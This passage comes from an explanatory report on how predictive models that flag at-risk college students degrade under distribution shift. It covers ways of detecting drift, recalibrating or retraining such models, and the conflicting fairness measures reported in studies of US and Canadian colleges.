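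No group had the worst predictions at every college. To protect its students, a college therefore has to measure accuracy for each group in its own data, not only for a group that had poor predictions elsewhere, and repeat the measurement as the cohorts change.

### Across the start of the pandemic

The pandemic was an abrupt change that researchers could date. In an earlier study of ASSISTments, *Knowledge Tracing Over Time*, Lee, Croteau and colleagues (2023) split the data at March 12, 2020, and trained BKT separately on each part. On answers from after that date, BKT with forgetting had an AUC of 0.770 when trained on data from the same period and 0.742 when trained on earlier data. On answers from before that date, the drop was about twice as large, from 0.774 when trained on data from the same period to 0.717 when trained on later data.

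These losses are real but limited, and BKT was often more stable in ordinary comparisons between years. A model trained on 2018–19 had AUCs of 0.687, 0.683 and 0.694 in the next three school years, which shows no downward trend. But 2018–19 had little data, and a model trained on 2020–21 did much better on 2021–22, with an AUC of 0.757.

Studies predicting course results and retention have also had mixed results. Yao and colleagues report that Xu and Wilson (2021) found retention models imperfect during the pandemic but still useful under certain conditions. Sonnleitner, Madou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of early student performance prediction given concept drift*, found that simple models did best when study behavior changed during the pandemic. A linear regression with two hand-made features was more accurate and less biased than commonly used models with many features. They suggest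 keeping such a model as a fallback.

*Explainable Learning Analytics* (Tiukhova, Vemuri and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of neural networks on course results. It followed two first-year university courses in Belgium, accounting and economics, from 2018–19 to 2020–21, each with about 700 students a year. The researchers used 16 measures of activity on the learning platform to predict who would pass the exam. They compared eight kinds of model, including a feed-forward network and TabNet, a neural network for data in tables.

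Even between the first two accounting cohorts, both before the pandemic, 10 of the 16 measures had significantly different distributions. Still, the old models did only slightly worse on the new students, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The next year, during the pandemic, 14 measures changed, and retraining significantly improved five of the eight models.

The economics course ran in the spring, so the first lockdown interrupted its second cohort. Thirteen features changed, but none of the old models showed a statistically significant loss of predictive performance, so counting changed features would have been a poor way to judge whether these models still worked.

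The economics result doesn't rule out that the models got worse in the lockdown year. The researchers tested on ten groups of about 70 students, too few to detect a modest loss, and six of the eight models had lower average scores that year. They also used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failing students and the share of passing students that a model classifies correctly, which doesn't show whether predicted risks are too high or too low. The failure rate in economics fell from 54% to 38% in the lockdown year and returned to 54% the year after, so probabilities learned from one cohort could easily have been wrong for another.

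### Which features stay important

A model can stay accurate while the reasons for its predictions change. Tiukhova and colleagues checked for this with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature raised or lowered a prediction. They ranked each model's features and looked at the top eight.

Total time on the platform stayed among the top eight features for every kind of model, in both courses and in every comparison between years. The number of sessions was also fairly stable. More specific habits, such as being active on the first day of the week, were important in some years and models but not in others. These features covered the whole course, so the study can't show which early signs of trouble are stable.

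The neural networks' feature rankings were less stable than those of naive Bayes, a probability model and the simplest of the models. The researchers trained and tested each type of model separately on consecutive accounting cohorts, then compared the lists of the eight highest-ranked features out of 16. For naive Bayes, the two lists overlapped by 91% before the pandemic and 85% across its start. The overlap was 69% and 60% for the feed-forward network, and 61% and 58% for TabNet. Two random lists of eight would overlap by 50% on average.

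Some of this instability may come from how the network is trained rather than from changes in the students. When two features carry similar information, such as the number of active days and the number of sessions, a network can use either one and predict equally well. An instructor who bases study advice on a network's ranking could then recommend different habits to each cohort even though what helps students pass hasn't changed.

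## How to detect a shift and update the model

The researchers in the previous section could measure a model's decline because they already knew how the students had done, but a college using a model has to wait to find out. If it predicts in fall 2026 which new students will graduate within four years, it can't fully check those predictions until summer 2030. By then it will have used the model on three more cohorts.

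When outcomes arrive late, problems are discovered late by the same amount. *What Changed?* (2026) describes a detector that needed about 1,300 cases to detect a change in how features relate to outcomes. It needed 2,300 when the outcomes arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. The delays didn't slow its detection of changes in the features themselves, which doesn't require outcomes.

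Partial outcomes can be worse than none because they can make a model look more accurate than it is. Two years into a four-year program, almost all students with a final outcome are dropouts, since hardly anyone has graduated. If the college checked its flags against these students alone, nearly every flag would look right. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the general rule that accuracy figures are biased if the delay is related to the outcome or the model's decision, and otherwise only out of date. A safer way to shorten the wait is to check the model against an earlier outcome that the college has for everyone, such as whether students return for their second year.

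### Checks that don't need outcomes

As soon as the college has the new students' features, it can compare them with those of the training students. For a numerical feature, a common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|,

where F(z) is the share of students with a value of z or less. Suppose five students from the training year logged in 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 times in the first week, and five new students logged in 0, 1, 2, 7 and 10 times. Three of the five new students logged in at most twice, and none of the old ones did, so the gap at z = 2 is 0.6. No other value of z gives a larger gap, so D is 0.6.

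With groups this small, two samples from the same population would give a D of 0.6 or more about 36% of the time. With 1,000 students in each cohort, a D of just over 0.06 is statistically significant at the 5% level, though such a small difference may be harmless. A college is better off comparing D with its values from earlier years when the model worked.

The share of students the model flags is even easier to check. If it flagged 29% of 1,000 students last year and flags 38% this year, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. More students may be struggling, or a new learning platform may be recording fewer clicks for the same work. Staff should find out which before advisors start calling students.

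In *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction*, Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl (2026) tracked the predicted risks themselves at a South African university. Three models, two of them small neural networks, predicted which active students would do nothing on the learning platform the following week. The median weekly D, measured against an earlier reference period, was between 0.15 and 0.19, and in the worst weeks D was above 0.6. Yet the models ranked students about as well at the end of the two years as at the start. The largest shifts came in July and December 2017, probably because of vacations, so switching a model off whenever D was high would have meant losing a working model in both months.

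Feature checks can also miss a real failure. In the earlier example of concept shift, the number of missed assignments stayed the same, so D would have been zero. As *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) explains, a method that doesn't use outcomes can detect only changes that involve the features. In the records of 23 community colleges that Yao and colleagues studied, covariate shift grew steadily with the age of the data and was similar at every college. Feature checks would therefore have given similar results across the colleges, even though concept shift varied among them.

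### Checks that need outcomes

Once the outcomes are known, the college can compute the AUC and compare predicted risks with actual failures. Suppose 150 of 1,000 students fail and the AUC is 0.80. The margin of error is about 0.045, so a fall to 0.77 in one year could easily be chance. The number of failures is a more sensitive check. If the predicted risks add up to 150, chance will rarely move the actual number by more than 22, so 180 failures would mean the predicted risks were too low. The college should repeat this check separately for low-risk and high-risk students, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

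Software can also monitor a model's errors continuously. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) reviews 15 such methods. One of them, the Early Drift Detection Method, counts the predictions between one error and the next. It tracks the average p and standard deviation σ of these counts, and divides p + 2σ by its highest value so far. A ratio below 0.95 triggers a warning, and a ratio below 0.90 triggers an alarm. If a model at its best makes an error every 10 predictions on average, with a standard deviation of 8, the highest value is 26. If the average later drops to 9 and the standard deviation to 7.5, the ratio is 24/26 = 0.92, which triggers a warning. If they drop further to 8 and 7, the ratio is 22/26 = 0.85, which triggers the alarm, and the software retrains the model on the cases since the warning.

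A detector that tracks the order of a model's errors suits a tutoring program, where each prediction can be checked within seconds. It is of little use in a course where all the grades arrive on the same day, because the errors then have no meaningful order. Such detectors also can't identify the cause of a change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that ordinary detectors don't distinguish changes caused by the model's own predictions from other changes. If tutoring keeps many flagged students from failing, the detector may signal a problem even though the model was right to flag them.

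### Weighting old students to resemble new ones

The right repair depends on the kind of shift and on which outcomes the college already has:

| Repair | What it addresses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting, including kernel mean matching | Covariate shift | Old students' features and outcomes, new students' features |
| Recalibration | Label shift, and other changes that leave the ranking intact | Outcomes of a few hundred recent students |
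| Retraining on a rolling window | Concept shift | Outcomes of one or more whole recent cohorts |
| Fine-tuning with frozen layers | Concept shift in the later layers, when recent data are scarce | The trained network and some recent outcomes |

Only importance weighting works before any new outcomes arrive. It multiplies each old student's contribution to the training loss by

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

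which is how much more common the student's features are among the new students. In the earlier example of covariate shift, the share who missed the first assignment rose from 20% to 40%. Old students who missed it get a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2, and the others get 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. With many features, the developer can instead train a classifier to tell old students from new ones. If both groups are the same size and the classifier gives an old student an 80% chance of being new, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

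Weighting assumes that P(Y|X) hasn't changed and that every kind of new student also appears in the old data. Even when both assumptions hold, it may not improve the predictions. In the example, the estimated risks remain 60% and 10%, because the weights multiply the numbers of failing and passing students in each group by the same factor. Weighting helps when a model is too simple to fit all students well, because it makes the model fit those who resemble the new students more closely.

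Weighting the old students unequally also reduces the effective sample size, which is usually calculated as (Σw)²/Σw². If 100 of 1,000 old students have a weight of 5.5 and the rest have 0.5, the weighted data are only about as informative as data from 308 equally weighted students.

A Belgian study shows how this can go wrong. Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning*, wanted to predict the financial literacy of 15-year-olds in Wallonia, where nobody had tested it, from data on 5,675 students in Flanders. To check the method, they first predicted math and reading scores, which they had for both regions. They used a tree-based model, not a neural network. The table shows the typical error (the root-mean-square error) in Wallonia, on a scale where 40 points are roughly a year of school:

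| Training data | Math | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flanders, unweighted | 51.6 | 52.1 |
| Flanders, weighted | 52.4 | 57.9 |
| Wallonia | 43.4 | 47.6 |

Weighting made both predictions worse. The classifier could tell most Flemish students apart from Walloon ones, so most Flemish students got very small weights and the model lost useful data. Limiting the extreme weights didn't fix this. Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues suggest that covariate shift wasn't a serious problem here. But the model trained in Wallonia did clearly better in math despite training on fewer students, so the relationship between features and scores probably differed between the regions, and weighting can't correct that. In their simulations, where the relationship stayed the same, weighting helped only when the two populations differed greatly.

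Kernel mean matching finds the weights without estimating p_new or p_old. It first measures how similar two students are, often with k(x, z) = e^(−‖x − z‖²/σ²), which is 1 for identical students and close to 0 for very different ones. With m old students, it chooses weights β that minimize

½βᵀKβ − mκᵀβ.

K contains the similarities between old students, and κᵢ is the average similarity of old student i to the new students. The first term penalizes putting too much weight on many near-identical students, and the second increases the weights of old students who resemble the new ones. The developer also caps each weight and keeps the average weight close to 1. If similarity is 1 for students who did the same with the first assignment and 0 otherwise, minimizing gives the same weights as before, 2 and 0.75.

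The evidence for instance weighting is mixed. In *Evaluation of the Instance Weighting Strategy for Transfer Learning*, Luzan and Brooks (2024) used it to adapt attrition models to another institution. The adapted models fit better overall and for every demographic group in the study.

In *Transfer Learning for Predictive Models in Massive Open Online Courses*, Boyer and Veeramachaneni (2017) used logistic regression to predict which learners would stop doing the problems in three consecutive runs of an MIT online course on circuits. The weighted model sometimes did better than the unweighted one and sometimes worse, so weighting had no clear benefit. In two of the three comparisons between runs, a model trained on an earlier run had an AUC at least 0.1 lower than a model trained on the run being predicted, most clearly for predictions one week ahead. In week four, models trained only on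 the first weeks of the current run did about as well as the transferred ones. Training on the current run works only for short-term outcomes, because final results such as passing aren't known by then.

### Recalibrating, retraining and fine-tuning

Recalibration leaves the model alone and corrects its scores. The developer takes recent students with known outcomes and fits

p_new = 1/(1 + e^(−(a + b·logit(p)))),

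where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The number a moves all risks up or down, and a b below 1 makes extreme risks less extreme. With a = −0.5 and b = 0.8, a predicted risk of 80% becomes 65%. The correction for a new failure rate in the earlier section is the special case b = 1. Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl's recalibration lowered the Brier score of their three models from about 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19. But like the simpler correction, recalibration can't change the order of the students as long as b is positive.

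Retraining on a rolling window replaces the whole model each year with one trained only on the most recent cohorts. It can follow a concept shift, and it discards old cohorts that might make predictions worse, but the outcomes it needs again arrive late. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) tests this approach on loans, with a 2015 model trained on loans issued between 2012 and 2014. A loan from December 2014 can still default years later, so no lender could have had all those outcomes in 2015. For the college that predicts four-year graduation in fall 2026, the newest cohort with complete outcomes entered in 2022.

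It's hard to say how much frequent retraining helps. Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl updated their models whenever new outcomes arrived and saw no lasting decline, but they didn't test an unchanged model for comparison. Updating the flagging threshold as well brought no gain.

Fine-tuning is a compromise between keeping the old neural network and training a new one. The developer freezes the weights of the early layers and continues training the rest on data from recent students. A network with 20 features, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and a single output has 3,457 parameters. Freezing the first hidden layer leaves 2,113 to train. Freezing both leaves only 33, which a few hundred students may be enough to estimate.

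Freezing the early layers assumes that they still compute something useful, such as whether a student is falling behind, and that only the link between this and the outcome has changed. If a new platform has changed what a click means, the error is in the first layer, and freezing that layer preserves it. Shoukath and Chakkaravarthy (2026), in *Enhancing Student Performance Prediction with ANN-Based Transfer Learning*, report lower errors after fine-tuning a partly frozen network, but they transferred it from some academic programs to others, not to a later cohort. They also scored "graduated", "dropped out" and "still enrolled" as points on a scale, so it's unclear what the improvement would mean for an advisor.

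### Borrowing a model from another institution

A small college may have too few students to retrain a model. In *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested whether four American universities could use each other's models to predict which first-year students would return. They tried logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks, and logistic regression did best. At two universities, every borrowed model ranked students about as well as the local one, and at the other two the results were mixed. The averaged predictions of the other three universities' models matched the local model at all four universities. Adding local data did not improve these predictions further.

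This is encouraging, but AUC doesn't measure whether a borrowed model's predicted risks are the right size. At the smallest university, 43% of students didn't return, compared with 20%, 6% and 2% at the others. An average of the other three models would probably have greatly underestimated the typical risk there. A college in this position should recalibrate a borrowed model on whatever outcome data it has.

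Borrowing networks from other institutions worked less well for community colleges. Yao, Cortez and Yu (2025), in *Towards Fair and Privacy-Aware Transfer Learning for Educational Predictive Modeling*, trained neural networks at four research universities and 23 community colleges, then tested them on community college students who entered in 2019. Borrowed networks generally did worse than local ones. Differences between the institutions in public statistics, such as the makeup of the student body and completion rates, explained 60% of the variation in the loss in performance. At 21 of the 23 colleges, the network from the most similar institution had a higher AUC than the average borrowed network, but usually still a lower one than the local network. The researchers didn't test averaging, which had worked best in the four-university study.

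Yao, Cortez and Yu also tried three ways to adapt a network without any local outcomes. Many of the adapted networks did worse than the unadapted ones. One method, pseudo-labeling, trains the network on its own confident predictions as if they were real outcomes, so if the network is confidently wrong about the new students, training reinforces its errors. Setting the flagging threshold using each college's past outcomes was simpler and worked better. The networks then caught a larger share of dropouts with no notable loss in overall performance.

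### A yearly schedule for one college

Suppose a college uses a model in week four of the fall term to predict which of its 1,000 new students won't return the next fall. It could check the model as follows:

1. **August:** Ask the admissions office, the instructors and whoever runs the learning platform what has changed since last year. Make sure that every feature still measures the same thing.
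2. **Week four:** Compare each feature, and the share of students flagged, with the same week in earlier years. Hold back the list until somebody has explained any unusual change.
3. **January:** Compare the predicted risks with first-term grades. If the students with the highest risks did no worse than the others, stop using the list for the spring.
4. **The next October:** Now that the college knows who returned, compute the AUC and compare expected with actual departures at each level of risk. Count the correct flags, false alarms and missed students, and record which of them had help.
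5. **The following winter:** Try the old model, a recalibrated version, versions retrained on different numbers of cohorts, and plain logistic regression. Fit them all without the newest complete cohort, test them on that cohort, and then refit the best one with it included.

The new version goes into use the next fall, so the most recent students in its training data entered two years before the students it scores.

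The college should also decide in advance when to switch the model off. It would be sensible to compare the model with a simple rule that flags the same number of students, such as those with the most missed assignments. Advisors should contact students on both lists, so that their help doesn't lower the measured accuracy of the model alone. Suppose 150 students leave and the advisors can contact 200 from each list. If the rule's list includes 80 of those who leave and the list from the best version of the model includes only 85, the difference could easily be chance, and the college should use the rule until a new version does clearly better on a later cohort. If a feature's meaning has changed and nobody can reconstruct the original feature, the college should switch the model off immediately rather than wait a year for the outcomes.

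## How errors fall on different groups of students

The yearly checks described above mostly treat a college's students as a single group. A model can pass these checks and still, for example, raise most of its false alarms about Black students or miss most of the international students who fail. To look for such differences, a college needs a definition of equal treatment, and the common definitions conflict.

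### Three measures that conflict

Researchers mostly compare groups on three measures:

- Equal flag rates: the model flags the same share of students in every group.
- Equal error rates: in every group, the model wrongly flags the same share of the students who succeed and misses the same share of the students who fail.
- Calibration within groups: the model is calibrated in every group, not only overall.

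If the model only scores students as flagged or not flagged, calibration within groups requires the flags to be right equally often in every group. "Positive" here always means flagged. Some of the studies below use it to mean a prediction of success, so their rates have been converted.

Suppose 10% of the students in group A fail and 30% in group B. In both groups, the model catches 70% of the students who fail, and 60% of its flags are right:

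| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Students who fail | 100 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 70 | 210 |
| False alarms | 47 | 140 |
| Missed students | 30 | 90 |
| Share of successful students flagged | 5% | 20% |

A flag means the same in both groups, but a successful student in group B is four times as likely to get one. No adjustment can remove this difference while the other two percentages stay equal. Let b be a group's failure rate, s the share of failing students the model catches and v the share of its flags that are right. Solving the formula from the first section for the false-alarm rate f gives

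f = s · b/(1 − b) · (1 − v)/v.

If s and v are the same in both groups but b isn't, f has to differ.

Chouldechova (2017) published this equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, during an argument about COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists had found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. The company answered that the label was right equally often for both groups. Both claims were true because the groups reoffended at different rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores, which holds unless the groups have the same base rate or the model never makes a mistake.

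Equal flag rates conflict with the other measures too. To match group B's flag rate in group A, the college would have to flag 350 group A students. Only 100 students in that group fail, so at least 250 flags would be false alarms. If the college instead equalized the rates by flagging only 117 students in group B, it would miss at least 183 of the 300 who fail in that group.

A college can also give each group its own threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with calibrated scores and two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. With a threshold of 50% for everyone, the false-alarm rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% nearly equalizes both the false-alarm rates and the miss rates. But the share of correct flags in the second group falls from 68.5% to about 54%, and the college now flags a student with a 40%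 risk in the second group but not a student with the same risk in the first.

### Choosing a measure for a college

The choice between these measures depends on what happens to the people a model flags. In court, someone can lose their freedom because of a false alarm. Colleges usually offer flagged students help, so the student with the most to lose is often the one the model missed. False alarms do more harm if advisors steer flagged students away from demanding courses.

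*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false-alarm rates aren't a measure of fairness. A high rate can matter indirectly, for instance if people draw conclusions about a whole group from it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) objects that the rate depends on how risk is spread within a group. Suppose 300 well-prepared students join group B, all succeed, and the model flags none of them. The group's false-alarm rate drops from 140 in 700 (20%) to 140 in 1,000 (14%), but the same 140 students are still wrongly flagged.

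Calibration isn't enough either, because a calibrated model may not distinguish between the students in a group at all. It is safer to count correct flags, false alarms and missed students separately for each group.

The college has to repeat the count every year, because a shift can change one measure without changing another. Label shift doesn't change the error rates, but it changes the share of flags that are right, as in the first section's example with 150 and then 100 failing students. Under covariate shift, the predicted risks stay correct but the error rates change. When more students missed the first assignment in the earlier example, the share of successful students who had missed it, and would be flagged at a 50% threshold, rose from 10% to 23%. Concept shift can change every measure. In the 23 community colleges that Yao and colleagues studied, differences in AUC between groups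 were larger where differences in concept shift were larger.

### Where unequal errors come from

When groups of students have different base rates, their errors will be unequal even if a model works equally well for everyone. A model can also work worse for one group, often because a feature relates differently to performance in that group and the training data contain too few of its students for the model to learn the difference.

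Suppose 300 students rarely log in to the learning platform in the evening. For 270 of them this is a sign of giving up, and 40% fail. The other 30 have evening jobs and study in the morning, and only 10% of them fail. A model that can't tell the two groups apart gives all 300 a risk of 111/300, or 37%. At a threshold of 35%, it flags all 30 students with evening jobs, and 27 of these flags are false alarms. Adding evening jobs as an input to a neural network might not help much, since it would have only 30 students with evening jobs to learn from, three of whom failed.

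The labels can reflect unequal treatment. If instructors mark one group's work more harshly, a model learns to predict the harsher marks. It will look accurate for that group because the college checks its predictions against the same marks. None of the three measures can reveal this, so the college would need other evidence, such as having the same work marked anonymously.

### Two studies of American colleges

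*Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2023) used a national survey that followed Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. It predicted which of those who attended a four-year college would have a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to finish high school. The 27 features included race, grades, preparation for college, family background and details of the high school. The study compared logistic regression, a support vector machine and two tree-based methods, but no neural networks. On average, 77% of the predictions were right.

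The table shows the results for the random forest. The last column follows from the other three:

| | No degree | Graduates wrongly flagged | Non-graduates missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 27% | 6% | 73% | about 63% |
| White | 28% | 12% | 65% | about 53% |
| Hispanic | 37% | 21% | 28% | about 66% |
| Black | 44% | 19% | 33% | about 74% |

Among students who graduated, the model was much more likely to have predicted failure for Black and Hispanic students than for white and Asian ones. But it missed about two thirds of the white students who didn't graduate and only a third of the Black ones, and its predictions of failure were right most often for Black students. A college that used these predictions for admissions would turn away more Black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated, while one that used them to offer tutoring would overlook mainly white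 and Asian students. Gándara and colleagues point out that the bias could direct more support to disadvantaged students, though they warn staff against treating these students as likely failures.

Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They used records from Virginia's community colleges to build two logistic regression models, one predicting whether a student would finish a course with at least a C and the other whether a student would earn a degree or certificate within six years. Neither model used race. They trained the course model on 4.4 million course enrollments up to fall 2018 and tested it on 754,209 from 2019.

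Black students failed a course, meaning they got a D or an F or withdrew, more often than white students with similar scores in the course model. Among the 30% of enrollments with the highest predicted risk, 52.8% of Black students and 46.2% of white students failed. The model underestimated Black students' risk, so if colleges had used it to decide whom to help, some Black students would have gone without help while white students at lower risk received it.

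To measure this bias, Bird and colleagues simulated a fairer list. They repeatedly added the unflagged Black student with the highest predicted risk and removed the flagged white student with the lowest, until both groups on the list failed equally often. When the list covered the riskiest tenth of students, the fairer version had 23.3% more Black students and 14% fewer white ones.

This method can exaggerate the bias. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model flags everyone with a risk of at least 40%. If all the flagged white students have a risk of 45%, while half the flagged Black students have a risk of 45% and half have 75%, then 60% of the flagged Black students will fail, compared with 45% of the flagged white students. The simulation would then add Black students with risks below 40%, even though the model's risk estimates were accurate. This effect can't fully explain the course model's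 results, because Black students also failed more often within narrow ranges of scores. It could matter more for the degree model, whose scores looked better calibrated except near the top.

The size of the bias also depended on how many students the college would flag. In the degree model, the bias was nearly four times as large when flagging the riskiest tenth of students as when flagging the riskiest half. In the published version of the study (2025), it was more than five times as large.

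Bird and colleagues note that if they had compared false-alarm rates, as most earlier studies did, they too would have found their models too pessimistic about Black students. The two studies don't contradict each other, because when groups fail at different rates, the same model can have a higher false-alarm rate for Black students and still underestimate the risk for those near the threshold.

The researchers also tested several possible causes of the bias. Cutting the number of other students in the training data to match the number of Black students didn't reduce the bias, so a shortage of Black students wasn't the cause. Training separate models for the five most popular courses didn't help either, which suggests the bias didn't come from Black and white students choosing different courses. But the bias was more than twice as large among first-term students as among returning ones. The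 colleges have no earlier grades for first-term students, and Black students were more likely to have been enrolled for only one term.

AUC was also lower for Black students, by 3% in the course model and 1.5% in the degree model. It was still lower when the researchers trained a model on Black students alone. They conclude that the colleges' records contain less information that predicts how these students do, and suggest adding high school transcripts or surveys of new students.

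### Whether the model should use race

The Virginia models show that leaving race out doesn't make a model neutral, because other features can stand in for race. Brookings' *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* gives socioeconomic status, school district and neighborhood makeup as examples. Nine of the ten most important features in the Virginia course model had significantly different averages for Black and white students.

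When Bird and colleagues added race to the course model, the bias shrank considerably, with almost no change in AUC. The model subtracted 0.3 from a Black student's log-odds of success, which would turn a 70% chance into 63%. When they added race to the degree model, its weight was close to zero and the bias grew slightly. Using separate models for Black and white students increased the bias further at most thresholds. Adding race had different effects in these two models even though the same team built them with data from the same colleges, so a college can't assume that a result from elsewhere will hold for its own model.

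Yu, Lee and Kizilcec found that including race and other protected attributes in a model at a large research university did not change its accuracy and improved its fairness only modestly, according to Gándara and colleagues.

Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues (2023), in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, review the arguments for and against using demographic data to make predictions about students. Supporters say that demographic features improve predictions and that ignoring race is a form of racism because it hides the conditions students face. Opponents reply that these features can reinforce bias, that the categories are crude, and that the predictions become less useful because an advisor can address missed assignments but not a student's race. Baker and colleagues conclude that colleges should generally use demographic data to check a model for fairness, not to make the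 predictions.

Leaving race out of the model seems a sensible default, though the college still needs to record it to compare error rates. The Virginia course model is a good argument for an exception, because including race would have brought help to more Black students at high risk. But the same lower scores could do harm if the college later used them to choose students for an honors program. A college that wants to include race should test the model with and without it on a later cohort, and limit what it uses the scores for.

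### Six corrections in Ontario

Many colleges can't make this choice because they buy their model. The vendor chooses the model's features, the outcome it predicts and what it optimizes, and the contract generally forbids the college from inspecting or changing them. The college sees only the scores. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested what a college can achieve by adjusting those scores afterward.

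The study used the records of 168,550 students, including 70,951 international students, who entered a public college in Ontario, Canada, between 2008 and 2023. The model used only what the college knew at enrollment, including age, gender and residency, to predict who would finish their program in the permitted time. Students who transferred or left for financial reasons counted as unsuccessful, like those who failed academically.

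McConvey and colleagues couldn't run their corrections on the college's system, so they simulated the vendor's restrictions by training boosted trees of the same general type and treating the model as a black box. They can't say how closely its predictions match those of the college's system. They also split the students at random, so the results don't show how the corrections would work on a later cohort. The records end before Canada capped student visas in 2024.

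After calibration, the model had an AUC of 0.863 on the 42,138 test students. The researchers then applied six published methods, some of them in adapted form, separately for age, gender and residency:

- GetFair looks for a single threshold that balances accuracy against equal flag rates.
- Decoupled classifiers recalibrate the scores separately for each group.
- The reject option changes predictions close to the threshold. It removes flags from a group it treats as disadvantaged and adds flags in the others.
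- Bias scores reverse the predictions that seem most affected by group membership.
- Bias mitigation estimates how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and replaces some predictions in the group it treats as disadvantaged.
- Group-balanced conformal prediction normally makes sets of predicted outcomes equally reliable in every group. The researchers adapted it to set thresholds that flag about half of every group.

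The table shows the results for residency, with domestic students first and international students second:

| Correction | Flagged | Successful students flagged | Unsuccessful students missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% / 8% | 8% / 2% | 44% / 56% |
| GetFair | 21% / 8% | 5% / 2% | 50% / 56% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 24% / 8% | 8% / 2% | 44% / 56% |
| Reject option | 29% / 8% | 12% / 2% | 38% / 58% |
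| Bias scores | 24% / 9% | 8% / 2% | 44% / 55% |
| Bias mitigation | 24% / 4% | 8% / 1% | 44% / 77% |
| Conformal prediction | 53% / 56% | 37% / 50% | 16% / 9% |

GetFair narrowed all three gaps, but it narrowed the gap in missed students only by missing more domestic students. The conformal method made the flag rates almost equal by flagging more than half of all students. McConvey and colleagues calculate that flagging half of 3,000 new students would give each of 15 advisors 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

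The reject option and bias mitigation widened all three gaps. As implemented in the study, both treat the smallest group as disadvantaged and remove flags from its members to help them. International students are the smaller group, but the model already flagged them less often and missed more of those who didn't finish. Bias mitigation removed the flags from 706 international students, and the published rates imply that about 580 of them didn't finish.

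McConvey and colleagues then repeated both methods, this time treating domestic students, who were flagged more often, as the disadvantaged group. Bias mitigation changed nothing, but the reject option now produced fairly similar error rates for the two groups. It wrongly flagged 5% of successful domestic students and 4% of successful international students, and it missed 50% of unsuccessful domestic students and 46% of unsuccessful international students.

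This is the most balanced result in the study, and it makes the paper's conclusion that no method brought consistent gains seem a little too pessimistic. But compared with no correction, the model missed about 510 more unsuccessful domestic students and 280 fewer unsuccessful international students. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the college sees a flag as a burden or as an offer of help.

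The results by age and gender were no better overall. For age, bias mitigation changed only 86 predictions, all for students whose age was unknown. In that group, the share of unsuccessful students the model missed rose from 37% to 67%.

The smallest group was the 42 test students whose gender the college recorded as unknown, a category that combined non-binary students, students who preferred not to answer and students with missing data. Without correction, the model wrongly flagged 6 of the 18 who succeeded and missed 7 of the 24 who didn't. Decoupled classifiers and bias mitigation changed neither error count. GetFair and the reject option each removed one false alarm but missed three more unsuccessful students, while the conformal method removed one false alarm and missed one more unsuccessful student. Bias scores removed all six false alarms but missed 16 of the 24 unsuccessful students.

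With so few students, these differences are weak evidence of how each method would treat similar students in future. Even the original false-alarm rate, measured at 33%, could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 57%.

The small group probably had a large effect on the predictions for everyone else. The bias-score method had to bring the groups' false-alarm rates within five percentage points of each other. Women and men already met this limit, at 3.4% and 6.9%, so the method would not have needed to change their predictions if they had been the only groups. With the small group included, it removed nearly all false alarms by flagging very few students. The share of unsuccessful students it missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men, or about 3,400 more students.

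McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", because a dashboard would show almost equal false-alarm rates while far more struggling students went without help. They recommend contracts that require regular audits, give the college information about the training data and let it have the model retrained. Without such a contract, a college can still ask for the raw scores and compare them with outcomes by group. Bird and colleagues point out that they needed only these data for most of their own analysis.

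### Corrections before and during training

Someone who controls a model's training has more ways to narrow the gaps between groups, and Gándara and colleagues tested four. Two changed the data before training. Giving more weight to successful students from disadvantaged groups did very little, while altering the features so that their distributions overlapped between groups helped somewhat, especially for Black students. The other two built a fairness requirement into the training. One of these, exponentiated gradient reduction, narrowed the gaps most but didn't close them, and it lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

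The other, a meta-fair classifier, reportedly narrowed the gaps in error rates and raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. A fairness requirement restricts which models the training can choose, so such a large gain in accuracy is surprising. Somebody should check whether this method had information during testing that the others lacked.

Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, tried to remove both a protected attribute and its effects on other features. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the student belonged to another group and had their record changed as a result. This requires a map of which features influence which. Kim and Kim tested four kinds of model, including a feed-forward neural network.

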